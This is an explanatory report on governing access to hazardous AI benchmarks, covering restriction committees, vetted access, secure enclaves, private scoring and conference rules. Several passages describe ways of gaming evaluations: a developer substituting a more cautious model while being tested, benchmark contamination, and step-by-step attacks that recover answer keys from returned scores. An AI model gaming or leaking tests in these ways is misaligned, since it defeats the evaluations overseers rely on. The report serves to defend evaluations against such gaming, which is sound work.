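Everyone who might decide what to release has a stake in the decision. A developer benefits from keeping quiet about its own model, and a benchmark's owner may overrate the danger of questions that took years to write. Governments have less to gain either way, but the H5N1 case suggests they may not want to decide.

Navaie would give each decision to restrict material to a small committee made up of the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the field. The members would have to put five things in writing:

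- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or controlled access could reduce the risk
- which level of the ladder applies
- the date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

A public log would name the committee's members and the categories of material they had restricted. Anyone could challenge a decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would review it. This is much better than leaving the matter to a company's discretion, but the lead researcher still votes on whether to restrict their own work. A company may also use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, although it must still name an external reviewer for major safety claims. The log also carries a small risk, because the category of a restricted file may hint at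 what experts fear.

Navaie tested a related scoring rubric on eight papers but did not test the committee, so it is unclear how quickly a committee could decide. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings four days after getting access, and a committee that takes a month could not approve each private warning at that pace. It makes more sense for the evaluator to agree on rules for private warnings in advance and let the committee decide what to keep from the public, which can take longer.

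### When an embargo ends

An embargo needs separate end dates for the finding and the test material. The finding that a safeguard failed can become public once the repair has passed a retest, or on a fixed date if the safeguard has not been repaired by then. That date must be soon because developers replace models quickly. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6.2 Astra in October, with other OpenAI models in between, so a report on GPT-5.5 held for six months would have described a model OpenAI had already replaced.

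The questions and answers can stay private for as long as the risk of contamination or misuse lasts. Navaie's review date suits hazardous items because it requires someone to reconsider the restriction without committing them to a release.

For an open-weight model, the owner should first ask whether anyone could use a delay in disclosure to prepare. If a hosting company or a DNA manufacturer needs a month, the embargo should last a month. If nobody can use the time, waiting only postpones the owner's decision about whether the finding will help defenders more than attackers.

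### When a developer does not respond

A software researcher who gets no reply publishes the flaw at the deadline. A benchmark's owner who did the same with hazardous questions would put the public at risk because of the developer's silence. The owner can instead publish the finding without the questions, giving the model's version, the kind of safeguard that failed, the date of the first report and the fact that the developer had not replied. Customers and regulators can act on that information, and an attacker learns far less from it than from the questions.

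Before publishing, the owner can try someone more senior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order of escalation for outside evaluators who get employee-like access inside an AI company. Each company would make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones to a government body if everything else had failed. An owner without such access can use the same order, though it may struggle to reach the board. The Canadian guide also treats government institutes as suitable recipients for jailbreak findings too sensitive to publish.

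The owner depends on the developer's goodwill more for some models than for others. All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark have downloadable weights, and their providers could refuse publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none did. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and may not get access to the next one if it publishes without the developer's reply. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator. The evaluator should get these terms into the access agreement before testing starts, along with a date after which it may publish without a reply.

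## Vetted access to the full benchmark

Some outsiders need a benchmark's files to recheck the answer key or rerun the test. Vetted access means releasing restricted material to named people or organisations that have passed a check and agreed to terms.

A click-through licence gives the file to anyone who ticks a box, and the owner may learn only their email address. Requiring people to write to the authors is a little stricter, because somebody reads the request. Nasri and colleagues use this route for their queries about viral sequences, which carry only a contamination risk. For a pathogen test, it leaves too much undecided, including who qualifies, what they may do with the file and who will reply once the authors have changed jobs.

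### From application to expiry

Suppose the university group has written a version of its troubleshooting test about a dangerous virus, and an evaluator abroad asks for the 200 shared items. A full procedure would have seven steps.

1. The evaluator applies, naming the people who will open the files, the models they will test and the parts they need. Someone studying which items are hardest may need only the item-by-item results.
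2. The group checks the evaluator's identity and purpose. It contacts the employer through details it has looked up itself, since an impostor would supply false ones.
3. Both sides sign an agreement that forbids training on the items or passing them on, says what the evaluator may publish and requires a prompt report of any leak. The employer signs too, because the evaluator may leave.
4. The group sends an encrypted copy and gives the password separately.
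5. The evaluator follows storage rules, which cover the machines that may hold the files and the model providers that may receive the questions during testing.
6. Both sides keep logs. The group records who holds which version, and the evaluator records who opens it.
7. The agreement expires on a set date. The evaluator then deletes the files and confirms this in writing, or applies again.

After sharing a copy, the group depends largely on the evaluator's honesty. It cannot see what happens on the evaluator's computer, and a signed confirmation of deletion does not prove that every copy is gone.

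### BioTIER

SecureBio's refusal test is a useful example because its makers have described both its contents and its terms of access. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the test's 542 prompts, and that each prompt had to win consensus approval over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three risk sets. Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 on research that people could misuse, and Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts, some of them deliberately close to the boundary with hazardous ones. The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 hazardous prompts.

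Marshall and colleagues offer their data on "reasonable request" to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, and ask people who want to evaluate models to write to a SecureBio address. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a gated request process for AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. These groups differ, since a new AI company or a virologist with 20 years in biosecurity may have no track record in AI safety. Neither statement defines a track record or gives a response time, so an outsider can't tell how much stricter the process is than emailing the researchers.

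BioTIER has no answer key, because it measures only whether a model provides the requested information, as judged by a vote of three language models. But the prompts are sensitive even without answers. They are in effect a list of the questions that specialists most want models to refuse, labeled by topic, pathogen and the questioner's apparent skill. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether its answers were right, and many may not be. Still, anyone who obtained the prompts could put them to such a model and recover some of what an answer key would contain.

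The topic labels need as much protection as the prompts. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one Catastrophe Avoidance topic, and Marshall and colleagues conceal the topic's name for safety. A developer with the full benchmark can identify the topic by running the test, and must do so to fix this weakness in its models. Any other recipient can do the same, so an owner who approves an application also reveals where current safeguards are weakest.

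Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers with access could train on the prompts, so they kept a held-out set to detect this. A gap in refusals between the shared and held-out prompts would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared ones, but it would not show who leaked them.

Developers that never applied for access still receive the prompts, though without the labels, whenever SecureBio tests models on those developers' servers, so vetting also controls less than it appears to. SecureBio sent each prompt ten times in the original study and now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later. Publishing these results gives the public useful information without revealing the prompts.

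### Who may ask a model and who may read the test

Marshall and colleagues propose a rule for each of the three risk sets. Models should refuse Catastrophe Avoidance questions from almost everyone, answer Biomedical DURC questions for verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and answer Related Biology questions for anyone. These rules cover what a model should answer, not who may see the benchmark.

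Access to a benchmark's prompts needs different rules from access to a model's answers. A vaccine researcher with verified access needs an answer to her own question and has no use for SecureBio's 149 prompts. An evaluator who checks whether a model refuses the most dangerous requests needs those requests, even though hardly anyone should get the answers. Every model should answer the 144 harmless prompts, but if SecureBio published them, a developer could train its model to answer exactly those and look more helpful than it is. A benchmark owner who applied the rules for answers to the prompts would release the harmless ones to everyone and refuse the most dangerous ones to the evaluators who need them.

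### Terms for other biology tests

*Latest from the FMF*, an undated notice from the Frontier Model Forum, offers the Virology Capabilities Test to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on the safety of AI in biology. The test had 322 questions at the time, and the Forum, an industry body, had supported the work. According to the same notice, a test from Nemesys Insights of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats would not come out until a review of its information hazards was complete.

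Developers appear to have complete copies of some of these tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran all 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 release of VCT and all 100 questions in that month's release of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Reflection scored VCT by exact match, which requires the answer key.

SecureBio is stricter with the tests that it keeps and runs for developers, and it withholds the solutions. Its terms forbid firms to train on any part of its evaluations, and it may change or decline an assessment if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. It also checks whether marked tasks have leaked publicly. SecureBio says that its procedures would withstand misuse even if a firm broke its contract, though it does not explain how. Withholding the solutions presumably provides much of this protection. SecureBio is right to aim for safeguards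 that survive a broken contract, because a lawsuit after a leak would not remove the material from circulation.

### Risk tiers for pathogen data

Biologists face a similar problem with the data used to train specialised biology models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for newly created data, with access rules that become stricter at each level.

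| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access control | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
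| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use | A secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of likely pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural strains | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

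In a secure research environment, approved researchers run their code where the data is stored and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for such controls. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should keep their access but that nobody should post this data where people can download it anonymously.

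The most useful idea for benchmark owners is to vet the use as well as the user at higher levels. A well-known virologist might qualify to recheck the answer key of a pathogen test without qualifying to keep a copy for teaching. Bloomfield and colleagues also want narrow, objective definitions, so that similar cases are treated alike. Their own levels do not yet meet that standard, because they depend on what someone could "reasonably" anticipate from the data. They criticise existing American research rules for the same wording, and accept that their definitions need more work.

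Some of the safeguards for viral data work poorly for benchmarks. Download limits help when a thief needs a huge dataset and a legitimate user needs only a small part of it. An evaluator needs the whole benchmark, and 300 questions are few enough to photograph from a screen. But a benchmark owner can consider each applicant individually, because perhaps a few dozen teams need a given answer key, whereas thousands of scientists may want viral data.

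### Where vetting can fail

Marshall and colleagues name shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent as obstacles to giving verified scientists more access to models. Benchmark owners face the same obstacles. These failures are foreseeable, but Marshall and colleagues cite no recorded cases, so their frequency is unknown.

A hardware key makes it harder to lend a login, since the borrower needs the physical device. It doesn't stop a colleague from looking over the evaluator's shoulder or a research assistant from receiving the decrypted file, so an agreement should name everyone who may open the files and make it easy to add people. If adding an assistant takes two months, the evaluator will be tempted to forward the password.

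It is hard to prevent recipients from sharing their copies, but sometimes possible to trace a shared copy. The university group could vary ten trivial details across its items, such as whether a plate is two or three days old, where the detail does not affect the answer. Two versions of each detail give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible copies, enough to give every recipient a different one. If a copy appears online, its pattern of details points to the recipient it came from. But recipients who compare copies can find the differences, and a paraphrase may erase them. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a watermark must also be hard to forge, because someone could frame another person by planting that person's mark.

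They also suggest decoys, which are false records that reveal misuse. A benchmark owner could plant a few items with deliberately wrong entries in the answer key. A model that gives those wrong answers has probably seen the key. The decoys shouldn't count toward the score, so the owner would have to tell legitimate evaluators which items to drop or compute the final score itself.

Intent is the hardest thing for vetting to check. An employer can confirm that a virologist works there and that her project exists, but not what she will do with the file next year. Vetting is better at screening out people with no plausible reason to apply, and it deters some others because their names are on record. Where a single dishonest recipient could do grave damage, the owner should share less of the benchmark instead of adding more checks. For example, an evaluator who needs to rerun a test might receive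 the questions but not the solutions.

Vetted access can amount to refusal if decisions take too long. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a precedent at the National Institutes of Health, the American funder of medical research, where committees decide who may use human genetic data. Decisions can take months, scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteeing applicants a fast reply and an appeal to a neutral body. Benchmark owners also need a neutral appeals body because an applicant may want the answer key in order to show that it is wrong. A small academic team may stop answering requests when its funding ends, so it can name a second institution to hold the files and take over the requests.

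Export law complicates applications from abroad, and SecureBio takes legal advice to comply with it. American rules generally exempt published information, but they can treat giving controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. An owner who decides not to publish a benchmark may therefore need a lawyer to share it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Owners should consider this before they restrict a benchmark.

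Checks based on affiliation and reputation exclude people who have neither, such as independent researchers, new groups and scientists at universities the owner does not know. The people excluded may include the specialists most likely to notice an error that the usual reviewers missed. Requiring a track record in AI safety also favours existing evaluators, because newcomers need access to build a record. An owner could admit an unknown applicant who has a sponsor at a known institution, share only harmless items at first, or invite the applicant to work on the files at a host laboratory. Each option takes staff time that someone has to fund.

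### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

Vetting can also leave one party with more access than everyone else. The best-documented example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The benchmark carries no risk of misuse, so the case concerns only contamination and fairness.

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI owned them and had all the statements and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, including rival developers.

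None of this was public when Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the benchmark, but explained the ownership and access only in January 2025, after criticism. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either, although the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

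OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, as Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the record score, which was already public, until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the benchmark.

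Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also withheld more from OpenAI in the next set of problems. OpenAI was to receive the statements of the original 50 held-out problems but not the solutions, and a company with the statements can hire mathematicians to solve them. In the harder Tier 4, Epoch AI kept both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems, while OpenAI had the other 28. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, five of them held-out. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but eight successes are too few to rule out a small effect.

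Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states beside its results that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. The statement appears in a June 2026 revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 private problems, the model missed only one, so OpenAI's access to part of the set cannot explain most of the model's success on the rest.

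### Should a developer hold the test of its own model?

A developer that has the full benchmark can run it during training on versions without safeguards, which it might never lend to outsiders, and act on the results before release. An outside evaluator may get a week with a nearly finished model. Liu and colleagues relied on this benefit in deciding that publishing ABC-Bench was worth the risk of drawing attention to dangerous tasks. Major AI firms were already using the benchmark to test models before release. Developers also read transcripts in bulk and may find errors in the answer key that the benchmark's owner missed.

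However, a developer with the full benchmark can tune its model to the test and choose which settings and run to report. If only one developer has access, its rivals have good reason to distrust any comparison.

Errors in a developer's reported scores are likely to run in opposite directions for mathematics and hazardous capabilities. OpenAI announced its FrontierMath score because a high score attracts customers, so the worry there is inflation. A high score on a pathogen test may bring expensive safeguards, so the worry is that the score is too low. A developer's own report that its model has become dangerous is therefore fairly convincing, but a report that the model is safe needs confirmation on items the developer has never held.

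Every developer that can protect a working set of test items should have access to one on the same terms. An outside evaluator should keep a separate set and run it before anyone relies on a low score to relax safeguards. The evaluator's income must not depend on the developer's approval. Industry funding need not disqualify a test if the test's owner discloses the funding and keeps control. Marshall and colleagues disclose in their paper that several AI firms helped cover BioTIER's development costs, and say that the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

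People who write questions for a benchmark should know who may get access to them before they start. In an undated guide, SecureBio told contributors to a test of laboratory skills that it would keep the data from model developers and might give others conditional access. An owner who has promised to keep the data from developers should get the contributors' consent before giving a developer the files.

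## Scoring a model without handing over the benchmark

An evaluator who holds a copy of a test can leak it, whatever the access agreement says. Remote scoring removes most of that risk because the benchmark's owner, or a third party both sides trust, returns a score without handing over the benchmark. Owners can mark answers that users upload, run the test themselves on a developer's model, or put the model and the test together inside hardware that neither side can see into. The owner keeps the answer key in each case, but other parties often see the questions.

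| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answer key | Who holds the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer server | Owner and users | Owner | Developer |
| Owner-run test of a hosted model | Owner and the model's provider | Owner | Provider |
| Owner-run test of a downloadable model | Owner | Owner | Anyone |
| Secure enclave | Owner | Owner | Developer |

### Answer servers

The user of an answer server downloads the questions, runs a model on them and uploads the answers. The server checks these against a key the user never sees, then sends back a score. The benchmark's owner never has access to the model. nuScenes, a dataset for self-driving cars, works this way.

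Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, plan a similar server for DGEval, their test of 1,678 questions on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. They withhold the questions and the answer key only to prevent contamination. Users would sign a licence and submit their models' answers, and the server would return scores without revealing the questions or the key. But a model needs the questions to answer them, so either licensed users will receive them or the server will have to put them to the model itself, which would make this an owner-run test.

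For a pathogen test, an answer server is the weakest of the three arrangements. Every user gets the questions, which can be hazardous even without the answers. The server also can't verify that a model wrote the answers, so a developer could submit a virologist's work as its model's.

### Tests that the owner runs

In an owner-run test, the benchmark's owner puts the questions to the model and marks the responses. If anyone can download the model, the owner can run it on its own computers, and no outsider sees a question. In *TRUCE*, a Microsoft Research proposal for private benchmarking, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out that everyone else then has to trust the owner to run the test correctly.

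Most leading models run only on their provider's servers, so the provider receives every question in readable form. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each require information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to examine the model's internal workings, which are a trade secret. The owner may want proof that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

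Some providers offer not to store prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether an evaluator could verify that they don't. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore keep two hidden sets of tasks. They tested OpenAI's o3 on the "semi-private" set, which they accept might leak through commercial models, but not on the fully private set.

The provider also controls the model during the test. An AI developer usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and could substitute a more cautious version, without needing software to detect the test as Volkswagen's engineers did for emissions tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier so that evaluators can compare the tested model with the released one. Developers take part voluntarily, so evaluators have little power to insist on this.

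A neutral intermediary could see confidential material from both the benchmark's owner and the model's developer, and tell each only what it needs to know. The American government's testing centre is well placed for this. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the centre has agreements that give it early access to companies' models, and others that give it private benchmarks from SecureBio, RAND, METR and Scale AI. But if the centre tested a hosted model in the usual way, the provider would still receive the questions, so an intermediary solves the problem only if it can also run the model on its own machines.

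### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The enclave can also prove what software it is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign a hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. Anyone who knows the expected hash can therefore check that a genuine enclave is running exactly the agreed program.

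Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Each side asks for the signed hash and compares it with the expected one.
3. The sides may exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
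4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the test and its scoring code, all through encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to the agreed people and shuts down.

The code review is awkward because the code can itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out passages, as long as software confirms that those passages call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

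The method has had two trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of a private model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a private benchmark. Approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic saw the evaluation code but not the dataset. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

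In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which both the model and the prompts were actually confidential. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that MLCommons had never shown to any model. Some of the prompts concerned chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights. In AVERI's test, the responses left the enclave, not just a score, and AVERI's staff decrypted and marked them.

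The trial is encouraging, but its protection was weaker than the full design would provide. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild every layer of the software to confirm its hash. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the enclave, even though the prompts had to stay hidden from Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits and publish no scores. A repeat on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would be more convincing.

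Even a perfect enclave set-up requires trust in the chip's maker, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) also concedes. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by having the two sides calculate the result together, exchanging scrambled messages that reveal nothing else. Rajore and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. An enclave took about 1% longer per question than an ordinary computer, while multi-party computation took about 230 times as long, sent 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 questions, and required both sides to know the model's architecture. Of the two methods, only enclaves are practical for large models.

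Large models are a problem for enclaves too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of communication between chips may leak information. Agentic tests are harder still, because an enclave that blocks outgoing messages also blocks web search. Secrecy can also protect a dishonest evaluator. If the developer supplies a version of the model without safeguards and can't see the prompts, an evaluator who receives the full responses could ask for real help with a weapon. Releasing only the score prevents this, but then nobody can check the transcripts for faults.

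The main burden at present is staff time for contracts and code review. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on such methods, which may help standardise that work.

### How scores give away the answers

A score gives information about the answer key. If a server reports the number of correct answers on a test of n true-or-false items, an attacker can submit "true" for every item, note the score, and then change the first answer to "false". If the score rises, the correct answer is "false", and if it falls, the correct answer is "true". Repeating this for each item reveals the key in n + 1 submissions. With four options per item, the attacker needs at most two changes per item.

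A cruder attack requires only knowing whether each submission scored above half. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version in which the attacker submits random answers without having to read the questions, keeps the submissions that did well and takes a majority vote among them. The attacker can make better use of the same scores by reversing the answers in the submissions that did badly instead of discarding them.

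1. Fill in all n answers by tossing a coin. The number right minus the number wrong averages zero, with a standard deviation of √n. Ignoring its sign, its average size is about √(2n/π), which is 8 when n = 100. A typical submission therefore gets about 54 right and 46 wrong, or the reverse.
2. If a submission scored below half, reverse all its answers. Every submission now has at least as many right as wrong, with an average lead of √(2n/π). Divided among n items, that is a lead of √(2/(πn)) per item, so the chance of being right on any one item is ½ + ½√(2/(πn)), or 54% when n = 100.
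3. Make k such submissions and let them vote on each item. The number of right votes minus wrong votes averages k√(2/(πn)), with a standard deviation of about √k.
4. The majority is right if that difference is above zero. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives √(2k/(πn)), so the chance is about Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

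With 100 items and 100 submissions, this is Φ(0.80), or about 79%. Discarding the low scorers would give about 71%.

| Random submissions | Share of a 100-item key recovered | Share of a 1,000-item key recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 53% |
| 100 | 79% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 79% |

The attacker who scores 79% has learned nothing about the subject and would still get 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt showed this in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack's final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

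The leak affects every arrangement that returns scores repeatedly. In an owner-run test or an enclave, a developer could submit a program that gives prearranged answers, although somebody would probably notice within a hundred runs. Honest developers can exploit the scores unintentionally by testing many versions and keeping the one that does best. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the top scorer.

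### Limits, rounding and the Ladder

The simplest defence is to limit the number of submissions. As the table shows, ten submissions gain an attacker almost nothing on a 1,000-item test but add ten points to a guesser's score on a 100-item test. Returning separate scores for each section weakens the limit, because an attacker can then test an item in every section with one submission.

Rounding scores protects a benchmark's answers less than it seems to. Suppose a server rounds scores on a 100-item test to the nearest ten points. An attacker sends random submissions until one scores 50% and another scores 60%. The attacker then repeatedly halves the set of answers that differ between the two, checking the score each time, until changing a single answer moves the score from 50% to 60%. The submission that scores 50% now has exactly 54 right answers. Correcting any wrong answer in it raises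 the reported score to 60%, while spoiling a right one leaves it at 50%. The search takes about a dozen extra submissions, and then the item-by-item attack works as before.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own method, reveals much less. The server stores each user's best reported score and reports a new one only if it is better by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a best score of 60% and a margin of five points, a user gets "60%" back whether the new submission scored 48% or 64%. Random submissions soon stop beating the best score, so the attacker has few useful ones to combine. In the version meant for practical use, the server sets the margin to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one, so nobody has to choose it.

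In the simulation, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. Honest users lost little. When Blum and Hardt applied the method to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking barely changed. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. For k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with √(k/n). With 100 submissions, the Ladder's formula still allows an error of about 20 points on a test of 4,000 items, and on 100 items it guarantees nothing useful. Most hazardous-capability tests have a few hundred items.

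Users with several accounts can defeat both submission limits and the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to keep the Ladder's error within a fixed bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An answer server therefore needs identity checks like those for vetted access.

The Ladder is also designed for users who want high scores. A developer that had removed a dangerous capability would keep receiving its old, higher score. The owner could reverse the rule and report a new score only when it was clearly lower, which would suit a developer trying to show that its model had become safer. The owner would still see every score and could warn others if one rose.

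### Proving that the test stayed the same

People who can't see a private test may suspect that its owner changed the items after seeing the results. The owner can settle this with a cryptographic commitment, by publishing a hash of the test before testing the first model. If a dispute arises, the owner shows the file to an auditor, who recalculates the hash. A match proves that the file is the one the owner originally hashed, because nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

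The owner should hash each item separately, so that an auditor can check some without seeing the rest. The owner must also add a long random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who had a question could hash it with each of its four possible answers and see which hash matched the published one. The owner also has to commit to one version, because an owner who published hashes of five versions could later produce whichever gave the most convenient score.

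Rajore and colleagues use commitments to prevent cheating in a quality check. The owner commits to every item before the auditor picks 100 at random to open, so the owner can't prepare good items just for the check. If more than 5% of a test's items were faulty, the auditor would have at most a 0.6% chance of finding no faulty items (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). However, the auditor sees 100 items, which may be a third of a pathogen test.

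An owner could still show the auditor a good test and run a bad one. An enclave can prevent this by checking the items against the published hash before it uses them. Without an enclave, the owner needs a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that the two tests are the same without revealing anything more.

A hash doesn't show whether a test is good, since a test with a wrong answer key also has a valid hash. Rajore and colleagues suggest that a program could audit a private test inside an enclave and release only a pass or fail. That would work for faults that software can recognise, such as duplicate items. But a program can't judge whether a question about a failed virus culture resembles a problem that an attacker would face, or whether the answer in the key is right when specialists disagree. Someone qualified has to read the questions, and remote scoring doesn't let outsiders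 read them.

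## What conference rules require and what submission systems can protect

Peer review already lets outsiders read unpublished work. In AI, the most prestigious places to publish are conferences, where anonymous volunteers judge full-length papers. Benchmark owners who want credit for a conference paper must follow the conference's rules on sharing data and code.

### The NeurIPS rules for benchmark papers

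The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. Under the track's 2026 call for papers, authors must give all reviewers, and the area chairs who supervise them, access to the data and code at submission, "without a personal request to the PI" (the lead researcher). If a paper is accepted, its authors must make everything public by the camera-ready deadline, when the final version is due. The organisers can reject a paper without a full review (desk rejection) if it breaks the access rule, and can remove an accepted paper from the conference and its proceedings if its data isn't public on time.

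NeurIPS already had the rule against personal requests in its 2023 call. The rule excludes even mild controls on access. For example, Nasri and colleagues give their viral-sequence queries to anyone who asks, which would not satisfy it.

According to its FAQ, last updated on April 7, 2026, NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to keep a held-out set private, for example to avoid contamination. They must describe the set in the paper, and the main contribution must be the part they release.

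Authors may also restrict access to a dataset, but only in exceptional cases where the public good requires it. They must use an established procedure that is open to a large section of the public, grants access quickly and is guaranteed to be maintained for many years. NeurIPS's model is PhysioNet, a repository of medical data open to anyone who has learned how to handle data about human subjects and agrees to the rules. Authors who restrict access for other purposes, such as shielding data behind a transfer agreement, risk desk rejection.

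NeurIPS leaves slightly more room for withholding code. The call requires code whenever the main contribution is something people run, such as a benchmark suite. But in its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS only strongly encourages code for papers on benchmark design, and asks reviewers to judge the authors' reasons for omitting it. An owner might therefore persuade reviewers to accept a harness without its marking program, on the grounds that people could use the program to train models, but NeurIPS makes no such allowance for the questions.

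### Why the organisers want openness

A reviewer who can't open a benchmark has to take the authors' word that it works. NeurIPS requires code for executable contributions because reviewers need to see how they work to judge the claims. The Datasets and Benchmarks track tightened its hosting rules in 2025, and NeurIPS (2025) describes the aim as turning reproducibility "from aspiration to expectation". The organisers also wanted datasets to remain accessible after publication, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that progress in AI depends on the quality and accessibility of datasets as much as on algorithms.

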